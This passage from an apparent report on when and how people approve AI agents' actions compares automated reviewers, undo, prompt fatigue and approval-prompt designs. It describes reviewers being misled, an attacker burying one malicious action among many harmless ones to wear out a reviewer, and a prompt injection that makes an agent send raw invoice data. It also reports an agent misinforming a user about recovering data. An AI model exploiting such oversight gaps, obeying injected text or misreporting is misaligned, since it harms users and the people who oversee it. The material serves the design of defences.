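Codex and Cursor rely more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar system, in which calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest.

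| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the reviewer | Reading, most edits in the working folder, and whatever narrow allow rules cover | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules permit | Allowlisted calls and sandboxed shell commands |
| What the reviewer can use | User's messages, tool calls and standing instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | The call, the user's request and instructions, and files it chooses to open |
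| After a block | The agent tries a safer way or asks | The agent tries a safer way or asks | The agent tries another way or asks for approval |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | No stated limit |

The products differ most in what information the reviewer can use. Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, so it can judge some commands that a person reading one line of text could not. Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where a job number came from. However, both reviewers may read text written to mislead them. Anthropic tries to prevent this by withholding such text from its reviewer.

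They also differ in how the user can overrule a block. If Cursor's agent still assesses a blocked action as sensible, the user sees an approval prompt. In Codex, the user can pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again. The coding tool Kiro prompts the user earlier. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a reviewer that approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and prompts the user in uncertain cases.

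All these designs greatly reduce interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Codex's version with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times, whereas manual approval would have required 720 answers. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Codex's and Cursor's block rates aren't comparable, because each sandbox leaves different actions for the reviewer.

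A low rate of interruptions doesn't prove that an automated reviewer makes good decisions. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a test on real requests that people had already approved, Codex's reviewer approved 99.1%. If some of those approvals were careless, a reviewer could score well by repeating the mistakes. Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, where the right answer was to refuse.

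The companies don't present their reviewers as guarantees. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* advises users to treat the feature as a convenience, not a security boundary. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. A reviewer also can't stop harm from actions it never receives, such as a bad edit inside the sandbox.

### Harm in real sessions

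Anthropic has published one comparison of auto mode and manual approval in ordinary use. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

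Anthropic found unrequested harm of at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Such harm was also more common with manual approval at every other severity level tested. The result agrees with the controlled experiment and comes from real work. However, three features of the comparison make the size of the gap hard to interpret.

First, the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, 24 in each mode caused serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all of these. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally harmful. This could happen if, for example, blocked commands made harmless auto-mode sessions look suspicious. The bias could also favor manual mode.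 Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

Second, the grading model may make the same mistakes as the classifier. When the classifier misses a danger, it has usually taken a user's message as consent. If the grader misreads the same message in the same way, it will count the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. The grader can make this mistake about manual sessions too, but in those sessions no classifier has already stopped the harms that look clearly unrequested, so the comparison would favour auto mode.

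Third, users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for sensitive work, so people managing live databases, for example, may have kept manual approval. Mistakes in that work would do more damage regardless of who reviewed the actions. Manual sessions may also have included commands that ran under a broad allow rule without anyone seeing them, so some of the harm could have come from an old rule rather than a careless approval.

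The comparison is therefore modest evidence that auto mode does no worse than prompts as people typically use them, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the user has agreed to

When an automated reviewer allows an action, the user has at most approved the way such decisions are made, not the action itself. This can be real consent, as when an employer lets an assistant answer letters without checking each one. But the employer usually knows roughly how the assistant makes decisions, while few users know which rules an automated reviewer applies.

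Many users also never chose the reviewer. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) recalls choosing auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He points out that the August default also applies to people who never thought about it. Claude Code shows them a notice the first time and lets them switch back, but dismissing the notice and starting work is weak evidence that they would choose auto mode on reflection.

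Anthropic sets only part of the standard, because the classifier also considers what the user asked for. Users can also print the built-in rules, replace them or add their own in plain language. Most will probably keep the defaults, which deal with dangers to software and data. If the reviewer lets Marta's agent buy a 6 a.m. flight, that means only that the purchase broke none of its rules and seemed to fit her request. By contrast, the program that Wu and colleagues trained on people's own answers tried to learn individual tastes.

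The rules can also change after a user accepts them. Anthropic explains that users who keep the default rules receive updates to them with new versions of the software. These updates are useful when Anthropic discovers a new danger, but a user who read and agreed with the rules in August may be relying on different ones in December. Her consent to the automated reviewer can become outdated, like any other advance approval.

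A company's standard can also be stricter than the user's. Anthropic's guide to Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser, describes a mode in which Claude can't make purchases or permanently delete files, even after the user approves its plan. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* says that Claude checks with the user before it books or buys something. Marta could therefore find that Claude can't buy her flight in one product but asks her before buying it in another, although her wishes are the same in both.

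Users can make their consent more specific by adding a few rules. In Claude Code, an explicit ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode. Marta doesn't need to understand every default if she knows the agent will ask before any payment.

### Watching the run

Experienced users of Claude Code turn off prompts more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent in a larger share of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring.

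That is plausible, but the interruption rate would probably rise even if people watched no more closely. A user who answers a prompt before each action can correct the agent at the prompt, but once she turns prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent to do so. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

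Most interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

To interrupt an agent, a person also has to be watching and have time to react. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and even a person who does can't stop a payment that takes one second. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which people control the agent before and after it acts instead of while it acts.

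The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. These questions can bring out preferences that no safety rule covers, such as which flight Marta would like. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request calls for them, so turning it on may remove some useful questions along with the routine prompts. Anthropic collected these figures before it released auto mode, so they don't show how large that effect is.

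### Short countdowns

A countdown gives a person time to interrupt a fast action. For example, the agent announces that it will send an email in ten seconds, and the user can cancel it before then. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists a fixed delay like this as one timing option, along with acting immediately, calculating how long to wait, and waiting until another participant responds.

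The designer has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. Suppose Marta sees half of the countdowns in time and recognizes 80% of the unwanted actions among them. If the agent goes ahead when the time runs out, she stops 40% of unwanted actions. If it cancels instead, 90% of unwanted actions are prevented, but so are half of the actions she wanted. Going ahead makes sense for an email that would be awkward at worst. For a non-refundable room, silence should count as a refusal, since she may be away from her desk.

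In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents, the wait for approval can end with an answer, a timeout or new information. When a person approves the action, the system checks it against the rules again before running it. If the conference moves online while the hotel payment is waiting, this second check could catch the change, but only if the system has received the news.

There seem to be no experiments on countdowns for agents' actions, so their benefit is uncertain. They suit a user who is already watching. A user who sees dozens of countdowns for harmless actions will probably stop looking at them, as people do with approval prompts.

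### What can be undone

Undo lets the agent work without interruption and lets the user judge real results. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these conditions to actions Marta's agent might take.

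| Action | Complete record of the earlier state | Marta can restore it alone | No outsider affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a private calendar entry | Yes, if the calendar keeps a history | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of a file | No | No | Yes |
| Book a refundable room | Yes | Only as the hotel's terms allow | No |
| Send a bank transfer | Yes | No | No |
| Reply on a public page | Yes | She can delete the reply | No, once somebody has read it |

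The last row is an example of disclosure, which no backup can reverse. Other examples are a private email that reaches the wrong person and a leaked password, although changing the password limits the damage. A lost file can't be recovered if no copy exists. Money is sometimes recoverable, but IT Brew (2026) reports a warning that bank transfers and other actions outside an organization's own systems are harder to undo. A refund also doesn't restore everything, since someone else may have taken the last room near the venue.

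Even a file with a perfect backup can be hard to restore safely. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy erased changes another person had made after the agent's edit. A method that merged the two versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the loss would be easy to overlook.

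It isn't always obvious beforehand whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were more severe. One author's assisted review isn't enough to establish which ratings were right, but the disagreement suggests that software shouldn't skip a prompt merely because an action is labeled reversible.

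Few systems support undo well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way of rolling back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still. To make undo possible, the software has to record what an action will change before the agent takes it. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether the project contains any and shows the result to the classifier.

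Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat actions that have already affected the outside world, unless the software recorded them. If Marta's agent pays for the room, crashes and resumes from a point before the payment, it could pay twice. Some systems record a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a booking, but this helps only if the booking can be cancelled and the cancellation succeeds.

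The agent is also unreliable about what the user can recover. IT Brew reports that an agent from the coding company Replit wrongly told a user that restoring his data was impossible. The company then made the agent search its documentation first. It would be safer to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, list recent actions with a working undo button beside each one.

Undoing an agent's payment may also require proof of what the user asked for. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. Each company can check its own part of the transaction, but none of their records connects the charge to the task. A mandate could supply that connection if the seller accepts one. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions.

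Many actions are hard to reverse, but the agent can often choose a form that is easier to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends writing drafts, doing trial runs, deleting files to a recycle bin and working in stages. Marta's agent could write the reply without sending it and reserve a room with free cancellation. She would then have to review the booking before the cancellation deadline, because after that the room is no longer refundable.

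## Choosing a timing for each kind of action

Marta can review a refundable room after her agent books it, but she has to decide on a non-refundable one beforehand. Both bookings may use the same tool and cost the same, so a scheme that sets one timing per tool will suit only one of them. A better scheme bases the timing on how much harm a mistake would do and when Marta will know enough to decide.

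### Sorting actions by four questions

Existing guidance mostly sorts actions by their consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It adds that users could set their own boundaries, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

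These criteria identify the actions that need a decision before they run, but that decision could come a month or a second before. The choice of timing depends on whether the user can foresee the case and how much details that appear only at the time affect the right answer. These two factors can vary independently. Marta knows that her agent will pay for a hotel, but whether she wants a particular room depends on its location and cancellation terms. She may not expect an offer of fare insurance, but she could have decided on Monday if someone had asked her about extras under 15 dollars.

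Harm includes lost privacy and embarrassment as well as lost money. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility into those the user can fully undo, those that need a compensating action, and those that are permanent. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an undo command alone doesn't put an action in the first group, because someone has to verify that the command works. Foreseeing a case includes foreseeing one's own state of mind, which Marta failed to do when she sat at her desk and banned taxis.

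With these answers, a user or a company can assign a timing as follows:

1. If the user would refuse the action in nearly every case, she sets a "never" rule.
2. If a mistake would do little harm and she could undo it alone, the agent acts without asking and lists the action for her to review.
3. If a mistake would cost more, but she can foresee the case and state conditions that software can check, she approves the action in advance. A plan approval or mandate suits a single task, and a standing rule suits something that recurs.
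4. If the answer depends on details that she can't turn into such conditions, the agent asks just before acting and shows her those details.
5. If step 4 would produce more prompts than she will read, an automated reviewer takes the less harmful actions and passes the doubtful ones to her.

Before asking at step 4, the agent should look for a version of the action that belongs in step 2, such as a draft or a refundable booking. It also needs a rule for when it gets no answer. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it.

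Some questions are less useful if the agent saves them for step 4. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at a fixed point in each run. On the benchmark with the clearest results, agents solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three tries if they never learned the goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they learned it three tenths of the way through.

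Supplying missing inputs, such as which data to use, made less difference. The success rate was 33% without them, 46% if they arrived a tenth of the way through and 36% if halfway. Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs stay useful until about the midpoint, although on this benchmark most of the gain was gone by then. The samples were small, and the study measured whether agents finished tasks, not whether people approved the right actions. The results still suggest that Marta's agent should ask whether she wants a cheap trip or a restful one when it presents its plan, rather than at checkout.

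### Who should do the sorting

No single assignment of approval timings to actions will suit everyone. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

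People agree more about some kinds of action than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners and found that 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 23% would never let an agent delete anything, and 56% would never give it full administrator access. A company could therefore allow reading by default with little controversy, but it should let each user choose the rule for deletions.

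Pochampally tested ten models and found problems with letting the agent decide when to ask. Most of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. Every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less willing to take an action when the user had not requested it, while a majority of the students still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. The models were almost equally willing to act whether or not other people would see the result. An agent that relied on its own judgement might therefore ask Marta before doing a harmless extra task, but post her reply in public without asking.

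The models also asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate of stopping to ask fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, the models followed them with at least 97% accuracy. This favours writing the assignments down as rules, which software outside the model can then enforce.

### When more prompts make a user less safe

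The procedure sends an action to the user without considering how many others she has already judged. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the effort of giving it. For an approval prompt, one can write this as

*p* · *r* · *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *r* is the probability that the user would stop a harmful action, *H* is the harm, and *c* is the burden of the prompt. If *H* is 50 times *c*, a user who catches every harmful action should get a prompt for any action with more than a 2% chance of harm. For a user who catches only 17% of harmful actions, the threshold rises to about 12%, because a prompt is less useful when the user is unlikely to judge it well.

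Each prompt may also reduce *r* for the prompts that follow. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

In this formula, *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum, *r*_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

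The simulation applies this reviewer to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Software gives each action a risk score and passes actions above a threshold to the reviewer. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but the reviewer has more to handle. The table shows the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through at each capacity.

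| Capacity | Actions passed to the reviewer at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions let through | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action for approval means 125 requests, and the formula gives an average reliability of about 0.49. Sending 64% of them means 80 requests and raises the average to about 0.65. The higher reliability more than makes up for the dangerous actions that the software lets run without approval.

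The software helps only if the requests it removes are mostly harmless, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner. Removing requests at random would let more dangerous actions through, because even a worn-out reviewer stops one in five of them. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, sending the reviewer every request would always be safest.

Turan assumed the shape of the curve instead of fitting it to data from people, so the simulation can't show that real users have a capacity. The idea comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulated its human experts, though they improve briefly before they decline. The evidence on real users is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but participants in Yan's experiment judged overreach no better when they had eight fewer harmless prompts to answer.

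The assumed reviewer is also far too good. Even at its minimum of 20%, it catches more than Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. But it never recovers, whereas real users take overnight breaks. The percentages also depend on one author's labels, and more than half of the "dangerous" actions only needed approval, so a careful reviewer might have allowed many of them. So 64% is not a sensible target for a real product. The model is more useful as a warning that a prompt about a harmless action can do harm even if the user answers it correctly.

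An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In a second simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan compared a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer with one that sends 26%. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under the stricter policy and never under the looser one. But after about 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under both, so asking the reviewer less often only delays the attack's success.

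A company could also cap the number of questions directly. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions per task reduced the measured demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the task score. Part of that reduction is automatic, because the measured demand rises with every question. A model increases it further for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking, such as one that asks a customer to confirm their only order.

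The cap did not cover confirmations that the service's own rules required. That exception makes sense for approvals as well. If Marta's agent has used up its questions on hotel preferences, it should still have to ask before making a non-refundable payment.

### Placing checks within a long task

Long tasks also require deciding where to stop for a check. If the agent puts the wrong item in a shopping basket at step 2 and the user looks only at step 16, the agent may have to redo most of the task. *When Should Users Check?* treats this as a scheduling problem. In a pilot study, eight people who supervised agents mostly followed the same pattern. They looked at the result, searched the steps in order for the first error, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

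The model finds the checks that minimize the expected time for all this. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish from there is the time for the check plus one of two continuations. If every step since *i* was right, the task continues from *j*. If step *m* was the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the fix, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the task continues from the last good step, *m* − 1. When each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the recursion is

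*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*i*, *m*) · [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*e* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean:

- *c*, *d*, *f* and *e* are the times to check a result, inspect one step, explain a fix and redo one step.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that all the steps after *i*, up to and including *j*, are right.
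- *Q*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that *m* is the first wrong step after *i*.
- *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks *j*, and *V* is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is only one choice. The team's example has five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. The example leaves out *f* because the user has to explain each fix wherever the checks are placed.

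With only the fifth step left, the user must check after it. There is a 15% chance that she has to inspect it, wait for the agent to redo it and check again, so

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 · (1 + 1 + *V*(4))

This gives *V*(4) ≈ 1.53. The program then uses that value to compare the two possible next checks when steps 4 and 5 are left, and works back to the start in the same way. The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5, with an expected time of about 7.5 units. Checking only at the end would take about 9.7, and checking after every step about 9.0. The early check saves time because the agent has only a 49% chance of getting both of the first two steps right. If the user finds that step 2 was wrong, the agent resumes there, and the best next check comes after step 3.

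In the team's experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did one version of every task with the model's checks and another with a single check at the end. With the model's checks, the average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, which is the 13.54% saving, and 81% of participants preferred them. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

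The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the comparison used runs in which the agent made a mistake. At the accuracy the team assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and extra checks would only slow those down. Users who do something else while the agent works would also gain less, because most of the time in the experiment was spent waiting for the agent to run.

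A larger limitation is that the model minimizes time and doesn't measure whether the result fits what the user wants. It assumes that every step is clearly right or wrong and that the user always notices a wrong result when she checks. Some cases in the pilot study weren't clearly right or wrong. In one, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which the researchers considered arguably worse but not objectively wrong. Marta's choice of hotel would often be just as hard to classify.

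The model also measures a mistake by the time spent repairing it, but a user can't undo a non-refundable purchase by having the agent redo it. This limitation matters more as agents improve. In the team's simulation of a 16-step task, an agent that got 70% of steps right needed a check after nearly every one, while an agent that got 99% right needed only a check at the end. For Marta, that check would come after the agent had paid for the flight. The team suggests that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A designer could use the sorting procedure to place those checks first, then use the model to schedule the others.

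### An illustration with 100 actions

The following example uses illustrative figures to show the combined effect of the number of prompts and the quality of each decision. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 2 are harmful. A filter sends 10 of the 100 to the user, and on average these include 90% of the harmful ones, or 1.8.

The example compares two rates at which users might catch a harmful action. The lower, 0.17, is how often Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands early in a session. The higher, 0.76, comes from Hossain and colleagues' study of a prompt that explains an action's consequences. People took about 33 seconds to answer that prompt. With the filter and this prompt, the user catches 2 × 0.9 × 0.76 ≈ 1.37 harmful actions.

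| | Prompts | Harmful actions caught, of 2 | Harmful actions let through | Time spent on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for everything | 100 | 0.34 | 1.66 | Unknown |
| Filter and ordinary prompt | 10 | 0.31 | 1.69 | Unknown |
| Filter and better prompt | 10 | 1.37 | 0.63 | 5.5 minutes |
| Better prompt for everything | 100 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 55 minutes |

By itself, the filter spares the user 90 prompts but catches slightly less harm. To catch more than asking about everything, it has to improve her judgement of the prompts that remain. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that the filter passes on, it helps when

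*s* · *r*(few prompts) > *r*(many prompts)

For example, if the user catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50, her average over 100 prompts is 11%. To beat that average, a filter would need to pass more than about 65% of the harmful actions on to her, which the filter in the example easily does.

Using the better prompt for all 100 actions would catch another 0.15 harmful actions and take another 49.5 minutes. That is more than five hours of reading for each additional harmful action caught, compared with about four minutes per harmful action caught in the first ten prompts. Reviewing more actions also leads to more mistaken refusals. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the better prompt refused about 14% of the harmless requests. At that rate, the user would wrongly refuse about one action with the filter and 14 without it.

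The difference between 0.17 and 0.76 doesn't measure the effect of the better prompt, because participants in the second study expected unsafe requests and caught 45% of them even with a conventional prompt. If ordinary prompts in the example also had a 45% catch rate, the filter and ordinary prompt would catch 0.81 harmful actions, and the better prompt would account for only about half of the improvement in the table. A user who sees two harmful actions in 100 might also stop reading even a good prompt.

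With the filter and the better prompt, an average of 0.63 harmful actions still get through. The user approves 0.43 of these by mistake and never sees the other 0.2. An undo feature could help with both kinds. It would help most if the filter sent every irreversible action to the user, because she could then undo any harmful action the filter let through.

### Timings for the trip to Lisbon

The final table applies the procedure to Marta's trip. Some actions need more than one timing. For example, the flight gets both a mandate and a prompt. If she can't answer the prompt before a fare expires, the agent could still buy a flight that meets conditions she set earlier, such as leaving after nine. The agent can ask about insurance in the same prompt, so an unforeseen question doesn't require another interruption.

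Her earlier ban on seat upgrades stays because she foresaw the temptation, but a prompt replaces her earlier ban on taxis.

If the agent books a refundable room and stays within budget, Marta has to answer only two prompts, one about the flight and one about the taxi, plus any the automated reviewer passes on. The renewal intervals discussed earlier determine how long her standing rules last.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can Marta undo it? | Can she foresee the case? | Do late details matter? | Timing |
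|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for fares and read invitations | Slight | Nothing to undo | Yes | No | Standing rule: allow |
| Add an entry to her private calendar | Slight | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Standing rule: allow, with a list to review afterwards |
| Answer an ordinary invitation by email | Some embarrassment | Only by writing again | Yes | A little | Plan approval that says which evenings are free |
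| Reply on a public page | Lost privacy | Not once someone has read it | Yes | No | Standing rule: never |
| Fill in forms on unfamiliar websites | Varies | Sometimes | Only in general | Yes | Automated review, with doubtful cases passed to her |
| Reserve a refundable room | Slight at first | Until the cancellation deadline | Yes | Somewhat | Plan approval, then review before the deadline |
| Pay for a non-refundable room | Hundreds of euros | No | Yes | Yes | Approval prompt, once the agent has checked that the conference is still in Lisbon |
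| Buy the flight | Up to 300 euros | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Mandate for up to 300 euros, then an approval prompt showing fares and times |
| Buy 12-dollar fare insurance | Slight | Perhaps | No | Hardly | A question in the flight prompt |
| Go over the 900-euro limit | Depends on the amount | Rarely | Not the reason for it | Yes | Approval prompt that states the limit |
| Buy a seat upgrade | Moderate | Rarely | Yes, including the temptation | No | Standing rule: never, unless she lifts it after a delay |
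| Order a taxi at midnight | Slight | Not after the ride | Not how she will feel | Yes | Approval prompt |

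## Wording and placing the prompts that remain

Because so few prompts remain on the trip, each can take more of Marta's time than the usual one-line question. A designer can use that time to show her more information, wait for a better moment to ask, or make her pause before she answers.

### What the prompt shows

A prompt can describe an action accurately without showing what is wrong with it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A vendor's note contains hostile instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and permits the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, she has to connect the attachment with the earlier copying step and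 with her original instruction to send only totals.

The team designed a prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for her. It has four parts:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a software record and not from the agent's description
- a short statement of what the action and the earlier steps do together
- links to the recorded events behind that statement

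In the invoice example, the user learns from the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so she still has to compare it with her restriction.

The team tested the ledger against three other interfaces with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface. Each person reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

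| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, restriction and a log of all events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
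| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 66 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so most of the reduction comes from having the information, and only the difference of ten between them can reflect how the ledger arranges it. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people answered about five seconds faster with it.

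The redesign mainly addresses a lack of information rather than habituation or the other causes of failing attention. The conventional prompt did not display the restriction, so even a careful reader could have missed many of the violations. Marta would remember at least some of her own restrictions, so the ledger might help her less than it helped the volunteers. The experiment also can't show whether people would keep reading the ledger after a week of harmless requests.

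If only 2 requests in 100 were harmful, the ledger would stop about 0.6 more harmful actions than the conventional prompt, but it would lead to nearly 6 more mistaken refusals and take about 28 more minutes. That isn't worthwhile for routine actions, but it could be for a few prompts about large or irreversible ones.

The statement of consequences must also be accurate. To produce it, software treats each new file as derived from everything the agent used to make it. In a separate test without participants, the software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for six. A user who trusts the statement may not check anything else, so a wrong one could do more harm than a bare prompt. Hossain and colleagues recommend telling users when evidence is missing, and they call for a study of whether people catch wrong statements. Even correct statements did not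 help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check finished answers from Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research agent. Half the answers were wrong. Each person checked four answers with the ordinary display of the agent's steps and screenshots, and four with a new display. The new display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the evidence, and put a green check mark beside every requirement the agent had apparently met.

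When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But they judged only 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the old one. Judging by the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their confidence in those mistakes was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

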